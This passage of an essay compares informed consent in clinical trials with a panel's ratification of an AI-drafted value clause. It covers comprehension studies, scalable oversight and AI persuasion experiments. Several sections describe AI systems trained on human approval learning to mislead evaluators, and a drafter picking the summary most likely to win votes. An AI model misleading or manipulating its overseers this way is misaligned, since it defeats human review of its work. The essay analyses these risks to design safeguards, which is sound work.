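Some people know the facts about a trial and still misunderstand their situation. The most common case is what bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception, in which a participant mistakes an experiment for ordinary care meant to help her. Tam and colleagues counted people as having it if they did not realise that the treatment might fail, and found that 62.4 per cent did not have it. It was more common in phase I trials, which are early studies done to find a safe dose and seldom offer much benefit. But participants in those trials were more likely than others to know the risks.

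Patients can know that they are taking part in research without understanding what that means for them. In a study of 50 American cancer patients, one of the 14 that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, all the patients knew that they were taking part in research and recognised its purpose. Only 20 per cent understood that the benefit was uncertain and that joining brought extra risk, and patients did not realise that the treatment was experimental.

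The misunderstanding was much more basic in western Ethiopia. Tiruneh, Yilma and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, questioned 338 parents in three districts affected by armed conflict. All had agreed to a survey of malnutrition in their children. Only 26 per cent knew that the survey had been research. Just over half thought it was part of the health service, and a fifth thought it was a health campaign. When asked, 27 per cent knew they had been free to leave the study, while 55 per cent believed they would have needed permission.

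The Ethiopian study also compared what parents said they had been told with what they understood. Sixty-five per cent said they had been told the purpose of the research, and 53 per cent said they had been told they could withdraw. In each case, the share who chose the right answer was about half that or less. The evidence is limited, because the researchers interviewed whoever was available and willing, and parents may have forgotten what they once knew. But a visitor who measures children's height and weight looks much like a health worker, and a sentence about research may not correct that impression.

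The twelve reviewers of Clause 7 could make a similar mistake. An official panel, a tidy summary and a ballot suggest that somebody competent has tested the clause and now wants final approval. A reviewer might read that nobody has lived under the clause, answer a question about that correctly, and still vote as though it were proven.

### Why the tests disagree

Results of 10 per cent in one study and 96 per cent in another may differ partly because the studies measured different things. In *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) examined 148 studies and found that investigators who said they measured understanding had variously measured knowledge, recall, perception and even satisfaction.

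Scores depend a great deal on how a question is asked. The lowest score for voluntariness in the table, 54 per cent, comes from a Korean study that asked whether doctors should try to persuade patients to join. A patient could know that she may refuse and still get that question wrong. Tam and colleagues found that 67 per cent of participants understood the risks but only 55 per cent could name one. On several points, people also did worse when they had to answer in their own words than when they had multiple choice, partly because multiple choice shows them the right answer among the options.

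Some studies also test memory. One Canadian study questioned people between two months and five years after they had consented, by which time they had forgotten much of whatever they understood on the day. An Italian study instead let patients look up the answers in the consent form. Their scores on questions about the study's benefits ranged from about 35 per cent to 97 per cent, depending on whether they found the right passage. Letting patients consult the form is a better way to test whether it can inform them, but a worse way to test what they had in mind when they signed.

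The instruments are often weak. Faisal and colleagues found only 16 with any published evidence of both reliability (giving consistent results) and validity (measuring what they are meant to measure). Three of these had strong evidence, but one was validated mainly among people with little schooling in a single country, and another used actors in scripted scenes. The questionnaire that investigators use most, the Quality of Informed Consent, did poorly, but patients can fill it in by themselves in about seven minutes. One of the stronger instruments requires a researcher to spend 56 minutes scoring a recording of the patient's recruitment conversation.

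Asking people whether they have understood is even easier, but it is close to useless as a test. In an Argentine study of 105 rheumatology patients, 51 per cent rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 per cent scored high on the test. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, found the same problem in a more tightly controlled study. They randomly gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention study. Average test scores ranged from 66 to 79 per cent across the forms, but the share who felt well informed or very well informed was 93 to 96 per cent, with no significant difference between forms.

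The reviewers' impression that the two-page summary made sense is almost no evidence that they understood it, because people seem to feel informed simply from reaching the end of a document.

People who refuse may be more candid about how little they understand. In *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, a Swedish-designed questionnaire study of men choosing whether to enter a trial of surgery against radiotherapy for prostate cancer, those who declined rated their own understanding lower than those who joined on every item. The difference was significant for four items, including the experimental nature of the treatments. Those who declined may have understood less, or those who joined may have needed to believe that they knew what they were doing. Most studies question mainly people who agreed, so anyone testing the twelve should also test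 those who vote no.

### What raises understanding, and by how much

Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 attempts to improve understanding, all tested in randomised trials. They could pool 22 of them. Better-written forms had the largest average effect, 1.73 standard deviations, and longer discussions came next with 0.53. Videos and computer presentations gave 0.30, which was not statistically significant. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, so a gain of one would take an average reader past about five-sixths of the comparison group.)

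The figure for forms looks too high. Only 41 per cent of the individual form experiments found a significant improvement, and many gains were tiny, such as from 69 to 72 per cent among 207 cancer patients and from 71 to 74 per cent among 188 heart patients. Larger gains came mostly from simulated studies, in which participants had no real decision to make. Longer discussion looks more reliable, though only six experiments tested it. In the largest of those, cancer patients who also spoke by telephone with an oncology nurse scored 83 per cent, against 66 per cent for the rest.

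Emanuel and colleagues tested length and wording together. The long form, which a drug company had used in a real trial, had 21 pages and about 7,000 words. The medium form had 14 pages, with simpler sentences, tables of risks and a timeline of visits. The short form had three pages and was based on a summary template from the American drug regulator.

| Form | Words | Average score | Could name the most common risk | Felt well informed |
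|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7,080 | 65.7% | 31.1% | 93.2% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 79.3% | 68.2% | 96.2% |
| Short | 1,376 | 69.3% | 57.3% | 95.9% |

The short form did no better overall than the long one, which weakens the case for a two-page summary. A short document may leave out information readers need, even if they understand every sentence. Emanuel and colleagues also cite evidence that when researchers attach a short summary to a full consent form, people routinely ignore the full form. Their own participants were healthy people who read online about a trial they would never join and could not turn back a page, so the exact scores may not carry over to patients. The comparison between the forms is sound because participants were randomly assigned to them.

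Another method is to ask people questions and correct their answers before they decide. In the spoken version, called teach-back, a nurse asks patients to explain the plan in their own words and corrects any mistakes. Nishimura and colleagues found only three trials of quizzes with feedback. In one, older volunteers who repeated a quiz until they got it right, up to three times, scored 89 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for those who took it once. Two smaller trials with psychiatric patients showed gains of about ten points that could have been due to chance.

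*Interactive Informed Consent* (Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues, 2013) describes a tablet program that combined a video, the ordinary consent form and a quiz. When patients chose a wrong answer, the program returned them to the relevant passage. Among 55 patients tested the next day, those who had used the tablet answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 58 per cent for those who had read the paper form. Some of that gain came from rehearsal, since five of the twelve questions had already appeared in the quiz. The tablet group also led on the other seven, by 68 to 54 per cent. Twenty of the 75 patients who agreed to take part never completed the test, and those who did were unusually well educated.

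Language models now make this kind of help easier to provide, but the evidence so far is mostly about the documents rather than how well people understand them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American medical centres and lowered their typical reading level from a university student's to about a fourteen-year-old's. None of the studies of rewritten surgical forms in the review showed that patients understood more. In a Korean study of liver surgery, the edited forms were easier to read, but reviewers rated their descriptions of risk lower. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, another review, describes a survey in which more than 80 per cent of readers said that GPT-4's summaries of cancer-trial forms had improved their understanding.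 This is weak evidence, because people's reports of their own understanding are often unreliable. The model also made mistakes when it went beyond the text it was summarising.

A good summary of Clause 7 would need the same testing as a good consent form. Bossert and Strech recommend testing a document on its intended readers, revising it, and testing it again on new readers. Ordinary readers can say which passages confuse them, but they usually cannot spot mistakes or omissions. This testing could therefore make the summary clear without making it faithful to the notation.

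*The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* reports an older review of 14 studies in which people who got more information and more time to reflect tended to consent less often. Nishimura and colleagues found no drop in recruitment in the trials they examined, so the effect may be small or depend on the study. A developer that wants the draft approved still has a reason to stop explaining once the reviewers look content.

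### Judging answers from an AI system

When patients fail a test on a consent form, the researcher knows the right answers and can explain them. AI researchers study a harder case, in which people judge work they could not have produced themselves. They call the general problem scalable oversight.

Early experiments gave little evidence that a machine's explanations help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that seeing an AI system's explanation made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was correct. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges a short written argument for each of the rival answers to difficult reading questions. These judges were no more accurate than judges who saw no arguments.

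Training an AI system on human approval can make its mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied a common method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. People had a few minutes to check each answer. The training made the model no better at the tasks, but better at convincing people that its answers were correct. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on reading questions and 18.3 per cent on programming problems. An AI drafter that has learned what reviewers like may likewise write summaries that please them, whether or not the summaries are accurate.

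Help that lets people check something themselves has done better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judge could not read. The models could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without help. McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found more mixed results with critiques of computer code. Their critic model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone.

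Two experiments from 2025 found that the form of AI help affected how well people judged claims. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check factual claims made by an AI system, with help from a second system. The help improved accuracy, but people relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one AI adviser or two who disagreed. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 per cent over the single adviser and brought people's confidence closer to how often they were right. The gain was about 15 per cent for people who began with mainstream views and about 5 per cent for sceptics.

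The pattern is a reason to have the hostile critic supply material that the reviewers can check, and to keep the drafter's reassurances away from them. It does not show that this would work for Clause 7. The judges in the story experiment could rely on genuine quotations because they could read English, whereas quotations from Clause 7 would be in notation that the reviewers cannot read. All of these experiments also needed questions whose answers the experimenters already knew, so that they could count the mistakes.

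### What the scores imply

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think present routines for obtaining consent are ethically questionable, if not plainly flawed. Sreenivasan would reply that they treat an ideal of understanding as a minimum requirement. The scores alone cannot settle this, because they measure how many people fall below a given standard, and the dispute is about what the standard should be.

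Rowbotham and colleagues tested 14 research professionals, most of them members of the committees that approve consent forms. Those who read the paper form answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly the next day, and none of them correctly answered the question about how the study's main procedure worked. The group was tiny, but if the people who approve the forms cannot pass the test, it probably requires more understanding than anyone needs in order to decide.

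However, some people's consent falls short even under a lower standard. In the pooled figures, a quarter of participants did not know that they were in research. *Patients' knowledge about their involvement in clinical trials*, a recent multicentre survey, found that between 5 and 10 per cent were unaware of it. Even so, a mother in Ethiopia who thought that the survey was a health campaign may have known exactly what the visitor would do to her child, which is most of what Millum and Bromwich ask for. But a quarter of the 160 parents whose children gave a biological specimen said nobody had told them about it, so they do not meet even that requirement. The questionnaires rarely ask people to describe what they are permitting, so there is the least evidence about the kind of understanding that the least demanding theory of consent requires.

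Much ordinary consent seems to fall short of Faden and Beauchamp's standard, and some of it seems to fall short of any standard. This doesn't justify being relaxed about ratifying AI-drafted values. An ethics committee and the right to leave protect a confused trial participant, but ratification has few comparable protections so far.

### A test without an answer key

Before a vote, developers could test reviewers on the questions about a value specification that have definite answers. They could ask reviewers to explain in their own words what the vote would put into effect, who could repeal it, and what the clause may never permit. Twelve of the studies that Faisal and colleagues reviewed tested people before they consented, when mistakes could still be corrected.

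The developer could also test whether the twelve reviewers can predict what the clause would do. It would compute the clause's verdict in twenty new cases, each with two possible outcomes, and ask the reviewers to forecast the verdicts from the summary. Someone who guesses will get ten right on average and has about a 2 per cent chance of getting fifteen or more. If all twelve guessed, the chance that at least one would reach fifteen is about 22 per cent, so one good score would be weak evidence of understanding. If the whole panel did well, the summary would have conveyed something about the clause. If the panel scored around ten, the developer would know that the reviewers had understood the summary but not the clause, even if they found it sensible. Someone other than the drafter would have to supply the cases, and they could cover only choices simple enough to compute, so the test would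 not cover the clause's consequences over five centuries.

A planted error would be a stricter test. The developer could give some panels a summary that reverses the clause's effect in one important case, then compare their approval rate with that of panels given an accurate summary. It would have to tell the misled panels afterwards and discard their votes. Equal approval rates would mean that the vote did not depend on what the clause does.

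Testing whether reviewers can predict how Clause 7 applies cannot show whether the clause is right. A researcher can correct a patient who says that a trial's benefits are certain, but a reviewer who says that a person living in 500 years should count for as much as a person living now has not made a factual error that anyone could correct. A panel could predict the rule's result correctly in all twenty cases and disagree with it in every one. That disagreement would be a good reason to reject the clause, and the reviewers would understand what they were rejecting much better than most trial participants understand randomisation.

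## Voluntariness when the drafter can predict and influence the reviewer

The twelve reviewers could correctly predict Clause 7's verdict in all twenty test cases, dislike every verdict, and still vote yes because someone had threatened them. Their vote would not be valid consent, because consent must be voluntary as well as informed. The voluntariness rules in research codes mainly address threats, bribes and deceit. An AI drafter raises a further problem, because it may know in advance how each reviewer will react to each wording of the question.

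### Pressure on patients and on reviewers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that a person is coerced, roughly, when somebody threatens to leave her much worse off than she is now or ought to be if she refuses. Medical ethicists use the word more widely. Suppose a doctor asks her own patient to join her study, and he fears worse treatment if he refuses, though she has never threatened it. Ethicists usually consider his consent invalid if the fear is well founded, and often even if it isn't, because he depends on her and can't be sure. In the Clause 7 example, a developer would be making an open threat if it told a reviewer that her country will lose the AI system that runs its hospitals if she votes no. An unspoken threat is more likely. A reviewer whose university gets a third of its research money from the developer may vote with that money in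 mind although nobody has mentioned it.

Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it clouds a person's judgement and she stops weighing the risks, such as cash for a kidney. Suppose the drafter forecasts that the system will cure dementia within three years of ratification. A reviewer whose husband has dementia may never consider Clause 7, which covers how the system weighs people in the year 2500. Philosophers tend to worry less about undue inducement than bioethicists do, because they think offers seldom destroy the ability to reason, and a cure is a good reason to vote yes. The problem here is that one vote covers both the cure and Clause 7. The search for a cure probably doesn't depend on Clause 7, so the developer could hold a separate vote on it.

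In a "no choice" situation, nobody threatens the person, but they have no decent alternative to accepting an offer. For example, a poor man may be able to get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial that supplies it free, and some bioethicists think this makes his consent involuntary. The encyclopedia entry gives the counterexample of a rich woman who will die unless she takes a drug with horrible side effects. She has no decent alternative either, yet nobody thinks her doctor must withhold the drug. Miller and Wertheimer, who proposed the fair-transaction account, count consent as involuntary only if the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options, as a robber's does.

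For the reviewers, the counterpart is a rival company that will launch a less careful system next month unless they approve this one. If the rival is real and independent, the twelve reviewers are like the rich patient, and their approval may be reluctant but voluntary. It is much less clearly voluntary if the developer created the emergency by holding the draft back until there was no time to write another. Either way, the developer can make refusing a better option. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* recommends telling people repeatedly that their health care does not depend on joining a study. Similarly, the developer could prepare a plain interim specification to launch if the panel rejects Clause 7, so that the rival's system would not be the only one available.

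Manipulation interferes with a person's reasoning without changing her options. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately bypasses her capacity to reason, for instance by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, a literature review, cites a report that investigators often overstated how well a treatment worked or played down its known toxic effects.

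The drafter could manipulate reviewers without any falsehood of that kind. Suppose it writes 500 accurate summaries of Clause 7, predicts how the twelve would vote on each, and submits the one it expects to win the most votes. That summary is accurate, but the drafter chose it for its effect on the vote.

### The babysitter's problem

Even an honest drafter may find it hard to avoid manipulating a reviewer. Ramana Kumar, who writes on AI alignment, explains why in his 2024 post *Consent across power differentials*, which asks how to respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a lot of control. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and say he wants in any situation she might put him in. She may know that he will say no if she asks whether he wants to go to bed, but will happily choose the dragon story if she asks which story he wants in bed.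 Saying nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because she can foresee the result of that too. So she can produce, even inadvertently, any sign that she is respecting his wishes.

Small influences on individual reviewers can have a large effect on the result of a ballot. Suppose ratification needs nine yes votes out of twelve, and each reviewer who reads a plain summary has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of the others. The draft passes about 23 per cent of the time. If a more appealing summary raises each reviewer's chance to 75 per cent, the draft passes about 65 per cent of the time, even though most reviewers would have voted the same way after reading either summary.

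Predictability alone does not make a choice less free. A doctor may be certain that a Jehovah's Witness will refuse a transfusion, but he would refuse however she put the question. A child's answer to a babysitter, by contrast, depends on how she asks. So the drafter's foresight threatens the voluntariness of the vote only as far as the reviewers' answers vary with the wording. The developer can measure this by giving similar panels different accurate summaries of a clause, including one by a hostile critic, and comparing the votes. If the clause passed with every summary, the wording probably did not cause its approval, although the test covers only the wordings tried.

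One commenter on Kumar's post suggested that the stronger party stay ignorant about the weaker one, since it is easier not to meddle in what you don't know about. The developer could keep all information about the twelve individuals from the drafter. But the drafter would still know a great deal about people in general, and Akbulut and colleagues report conflicting findings on how much tailoring a message to its reader adds. Ignorance would also rule out conversations in which each reviewer asks about whatever matters to her. Another commenter wanted a superintelligence to build an accurate model of him, run the model at the superintelligence's own scale and negotiate with it as an equal. As with Arbital's simulated electorate, the agreement would come from the model, not the person.

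### Whether good intentions are enough

Kumar believes that a hard problem remains even if the powerful party acts from love or a strong sense of morality. This seems right, since a loving babysitter still has to decide which story to mention. One commenter argued that a much smarter being that cared about us would often steer us without our consent towards things we would agree to if we were as capable as it is, much as a babysitter distracts a baby who is heading for danger. This is an argument for doing without consent, so it can't show that the twelve reviewers have consented, even if it describes the best way to treat babies.

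On some accounts, whether consent is voluntary depends less on the influencer's motive than on what he owes the other person. The philosopher David Owens holds that an influence invalidates consent when it wrongs the person who consents. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* discusses Carl, an investigator who nudges a volunteer, Alan, in a way that sabotages Alan's decision. (A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without removing any.) Carl wrongs Alan because investigators have a strong duty not to interfere with a volunteer's decision-making. On this view, the drafter wrongs the reviewers if it picks the more flattering of two equally accurate summaries, but not merely by having some effect on them, which it can't avoid.

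The drafter might pick a flattering summary without meaning to flatter anyone. It would still be responsible for an effect it foresaw, just as a doctor who uses Latin only to impress her patient is responsible for the effects she foresees. The better the drafter predicts people's reactions, the less it can claim that an effect was accidental.

Influence that nobody foresaw is harder to judge. Training on human approval might give a drafter a habit of using phrases that please reviewers, without the drafter or the developer knowing. Nobody would then have knowingly wronged the reviewers. But the encyclopedia entry notes that many people regard a patient's consent as involuntary when he is afraid of his doctor through no fault of hers. By the same reasoning, an accidental influence large enough to change the result invalidates the vote, and the developer should hold it again with a different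 summary.

Voluntary consent can't require freedom from all influence. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, 99 per cent of participants in a proposed genetic study had high trust in the researchers, and half felt a social duty to take part. If trust and a sense of duty made consent involuntary, any attempt to improve the consent process would make it less voluntary. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) sets narrower criteria, including that the party asking must not mislead or subjugate the person who consents. A drafter with no power until the vote can hardly subjugate the reviewers, so the greater danger is that it misleads them.

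Some wrongs may also not be failures of consent. In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa agree that predatory relations across large gaps in power, such as those between professors and students, are wrong, but they do not agree that such relations are always nonconsensual. Similarly, even if the reviewers approve Clause 7 voluntarily, the developer might have been wrong to ask them.

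### How well AI systems persuade people

These worries matter more because AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders, who competed for cash bonuses, included world-championship debaters, professional canvassers and lay people who had won a persuasion tournament. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

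In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people's attitudes 13.9 points further than the control conversations did and 6.0 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. They also tested an AI system restricted to roughly human speed and message length.

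| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| AI restricted to human pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |

In the third experiment, canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers fell 5.9 points short of the AI. In the fourth, people talked to an AI system or a canvasser and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group.

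Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of information. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12. Across humans and machines, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims people heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

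In the policy experiments, the researchers told the AI systems to persuade by giving information. A conscientious drafter that is only trying to explain also gives information, so its explanations might move the reviewers as far as deliberate advocacy would, particularly if it offered more reasons for the clause than against it.

Instructing a system not to deceive does not reliably weaken its influence either. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two versions of the model had a hidden goal. One was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. On public policy, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies and 8.8 per cent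 of the second's. Both versions did better than the cards on most measures, such as persuading people to sign a petition, but did not differ significantly from each other.

The findings varied by subject. On health supplements, the version told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views, and the manipulative version was the best at reversing them. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested its summary only on Americans would know little about its effect on an international panel.

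These experiments resemble ratification only loosely. Paid volunteers spent about fourteen minutes discussing one familiar policy issue with a stranger, whereas the reviewers have a month, a rival summary and a serious duty. The reviewers also know that the drafter is an AI system, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-written does not make them less persuasive. On the other hand, people usually know something about public policy beforehand, while the reviewers have no independent knowledge of Clause 7 to help them resist persuasion.

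### Neutral presenters, rival accounts and time

A simple precaution is to have someone other than the party seeking approval ask for consent. According to *Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent*, research guidelines raise concerns about studies in which a patient's own doctor seeks consent, because the patient depends on the doctor for care. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's research code, requires an independent person to ask instead. An independent presenter could similarly protect the reviewers from the drafter's warm manner, leading questions or reminders of who funds their university. But the presenter would still depend on the drafter for the reasons behind Clause 7 and for what to leave out, so even a neutral presenter could pass on a biased selection.

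Restricting the AI to the speed and length of human messages removed roughly a third of its persuasive effect, but people also rated what they had learned about 12 points lower. A similar limit on the drafter would reduce its influence on reviewers partly because they would hear less from it. A written record that they can consult at their own speed may be a better compromise.

An advantage of rival accounts is that nobody has to be neutral. If much of the persuasive effect comes from the number of claims, a critic who can make as many as the drafter may offset the drafter's influence, though Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one persuader at a time. They also warn that when both sides of a contest use the same few systems, power may pass to the companies that decide what those systems can argue. The hostile critic should therefore not be another copy of the developer's model. Even a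 well-matched critic could not give the reviewer reasons against a clause she doesn't understand.

The evidence for giving reviewers more time is better. In *Challenges regarding informed consent in recruitment to clinical research*, research nurses named rushed decisions and too much information among the threats to voluntariness, and time to consider as a safeguard. A follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests how much time people need. They asked participants for their views again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

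The developer could therefore hold two ballots six months apart and keep the drafter away from the reviewers in between. A reviewer who voted yes because of the drafter's fluency might well vote differently the second time. However, people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, and a rival may launch during the delay. A developer that cites a rival as a reason to hurry should show its evidence to someone independent, because a deadline takes away time, one of the reviewers' better protections against influence.

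### Refusing and withdrawing

Refusal protects people only if the other party has to accept it. Suppose each ballot has the 23 per cent chance of passing from the earlier example, and the developer may put the same draft to a fresh panel whenever one rejects it. The chance that at least one panel approves the draft is better than even after three panels and about 72 per cent after five. The developer could win approval this way without manipulating anyone, so the rules should limit how often it can ask.

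Research volunteers can also change their minds after consenting. Under the Nuremberg Code, a subject could end an experiment only if continuing seemed impossible to him. *The evolution of withdrawal* contrasts this with later guidance, which lets him leave at any time without giving a reason. Schaefer and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, argue that the right supports public trust and protects participants from an imbalance of information, an inability to hedge against risk, inherent uncertainty and unwelcome bodily invasion. These reasons, except bodily invasion, also apply to Clause 7, where the uncertainty and the imbalance of information are greater than in an ordinary trial.

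Most bioethicists think a research volunteer can't sign away the right to withdraw. Some people argue similarly that courts should not enforce a surrogate's promise to hand over the baby whatever she comes to feel, because taking the baby by force would damage her sense of herself as a person. Chwang disagrees with the bioethicists in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*. He thinks we should presume that people may give up their rights, and that neither the risk of exploitation, nor access to the body, nor irreversibility justifies an exception for the right to withdraw. People do sometimes bind their future selves with good reason, for example by signing an advance directive about their medical care. But even if Chwang is right, his argument is about a person who gives up her own right. If the reviewers made Clause 7 irrevocable, they would give up everybody's power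 to repeal it, including that of people not yet born.

Researchers accept limits on withdrawal when leaving is dangerous or impossible. In an infection challenge study, investigators deliberately infect healthy volunteers, and *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that a volunteer who leaves while infected may endanger himself and others. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) points to cell lines that laboratories can multiply indefinitely and send around the world. Researchers also cannot retrieve data that others have already used, and *Sharing and Safeguarding Pediatric Data* advises telling families this before they agree.

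The reviewers are in a similar position with anything the system does before a repeal, since nobody can undo a decision that has already killed people. But the infection itself makes it unsafe for an infected volunteer to leave, whereas a clause that nobody may repeal is irrevocable because someone designed it that way. A developer could defend the design by arguing that anyone persuasive enough, perhaps another AI system, could get a revocable clause repealed. That is a reason to make repeal slow and require more than one vote, but it isn't a strong enough reason to forbid repeal.

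A right to withdraw can also be weaker in practice than on paper. In *Comprehension of informed consent and voluntary participation in registration cohorts*, a study linked to an HIV vaccine trial in Tanzania, participants knew they could leave but thought they would first have to explain why. They also expected to lose health insurance, check-ups and free condoms, which mattered to those who did sex work. Similarly, if hospitals and power grids came to depend on a system that acts on Clause 7, people might decide not to repeal the clause for fear of disruption. They would then be in a no-choice situation, even though the original vote was voluntary.

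If the clause can never be revoked, the voluntariness of its approval depends entirely on the day of the vote, when the drafter's influence is probably near its strongest. Even if that vote is free of threats, bribes and tricks, reviewers who change their minds six months later cannot reverse it. Holding several votes before adoption, or adopting the clause in stages, would partly make up for this.

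A right of repeal doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because people may ask the same system that acts on Clause 7 whether the clause is working. By then, the system may be more persuasive than it was at ratification. The rules for repeal should therefore include a fixed voting date that the system cannot change and an independent critic with access to the system's records.

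## Approval as deference to a trusted agent

In Bromwich and Millum's example, Gabriel trusts his doctor enough to stop reading the consent form. The twelve reviewers might likewise admit that they can't follow Clause 7 and approve it because they think the drafter knows better. This needn't be lazy or foolish, since airline passengers also rely on a pilot whose calculations they can't check.

### Permission and judgement

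A patient who tells her surgeon "do what you think best" both consents and defers to him. She consents by permitting an operation that would otherwise wrong her. She defers by adopting his judgement about which operation is best instead of forming her own.

A person can defer to an adviser without consenting to what he recommends, or consent without deferring. A man may believe his doctor that surgery is his best chance but refuse it because he is frightened. A woman may think her doctor has made the wrong diagnosis but try his tablets anyway to humour him. Consent fails if the person has no authority over the matter or has been tricked or forced, while deference fails if the adviser is unreliable, even if the person chose him freely.

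This difference makes deference attractive to the developer of Clause 7. The twelve reviewers can consent only on their own behalf, but nobody needs a stranger's permission to believe an expert, so they could defer to the drafter on a question that affects billions of people. Gabriel can choose a doctor just because the doctor has a kind face, since Gabriel bears the risk himself. The reviewers' choice would put other people at risk, so they would owe those people some care in deciding whom to believe.

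Some philosophers think that trust can also support the consent itself. Tom Dougherty divides what a person must understand into descriptive information, roughly what the act is, and contextual information, such as its risks and the alternatives. Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, replies that either kind can be enough, and so can knowing that someone is trustworthy. He points out that people often delegate on the basis of trust rather than details. A woman going abroad for a year may let her brother manage her flat without knowing what he will have to decide. If Martin is right, reviewers who defer to a trustworthy drafter might also validly consent for themselves. The example doesn't show that they could consent for other people, because the woman can delegate only decisions about her own flat.

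A vote for Clause 7 would transfer trust to the system even if people kept the final say over everything it did. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes a trust-handoff, in which AI systems could do us great harm and we rely on them not to, from a decision-handoff, in which they make the decisions on their own, or nearly so. Both are matters of degree, and a long period of trust-handoff could come before any decision-handoff. An official who signs every decision made under Clause 7 without understanding any of them still formally makes the decisions, but is relying on the system not to do harm.

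### Waivers and broad consent

Medicine already lets patients, in some cases, waive their right to be informed or to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one patient who asks to be spared a tedious list of options and leaves the choice to her medical team or her village elder, and another who asks her doctor to lie to her if the prognosis is hopeless. Many patients would rather have doctors make some of their decisions. A common defence of waivers is that informed consent is a patient's right and not her duty, so if the right exists to serve her autonomy, she should be able to give it up autonomously.

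The easiest waiver to accept is one that the patient can cancel, such as "spare me the details unless I ask for them". General consent, which permits whatever the doctor thinks appropriate, is much harder to accept, and bioethicists usually want patients to decide step by step. But any consent leaves some details unspecified, such as the exact angle of the needle.

Biobanks collect tissue and medical records for studies that nobody has designed yet, so they can't tell donors what the studies will be. Under broad consent, donors agree to certain kinds of research, and an ethics committee checks whether each later project is of those kinds. According to *Patients' decision to contribute to a biobank*, scholars who favour this arrangement think donors can make a reasonably informed decision if they get relevant information about the prospective uses and the committee approves every project.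 Donors therefore approve a system of oversight rather than each use. Since 2018, American regulations have allowed people who give blood in one trial to authorise its use in future trials without agreeing to each one.

*If you give them your little finger*, a study of how biobanks lose trust, describes relying on broad consent as relying on trust. It uses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between confidence, which means having expectations of other people, and trust, which also includes acknowledging that one is taking a risk. Reviewers have confidence in the drafter if they read only the fluent summary of Clause 7 and expect everything to go well, but they trust the drafter if they read the warning that nobody can explain the clause and still vote yes.

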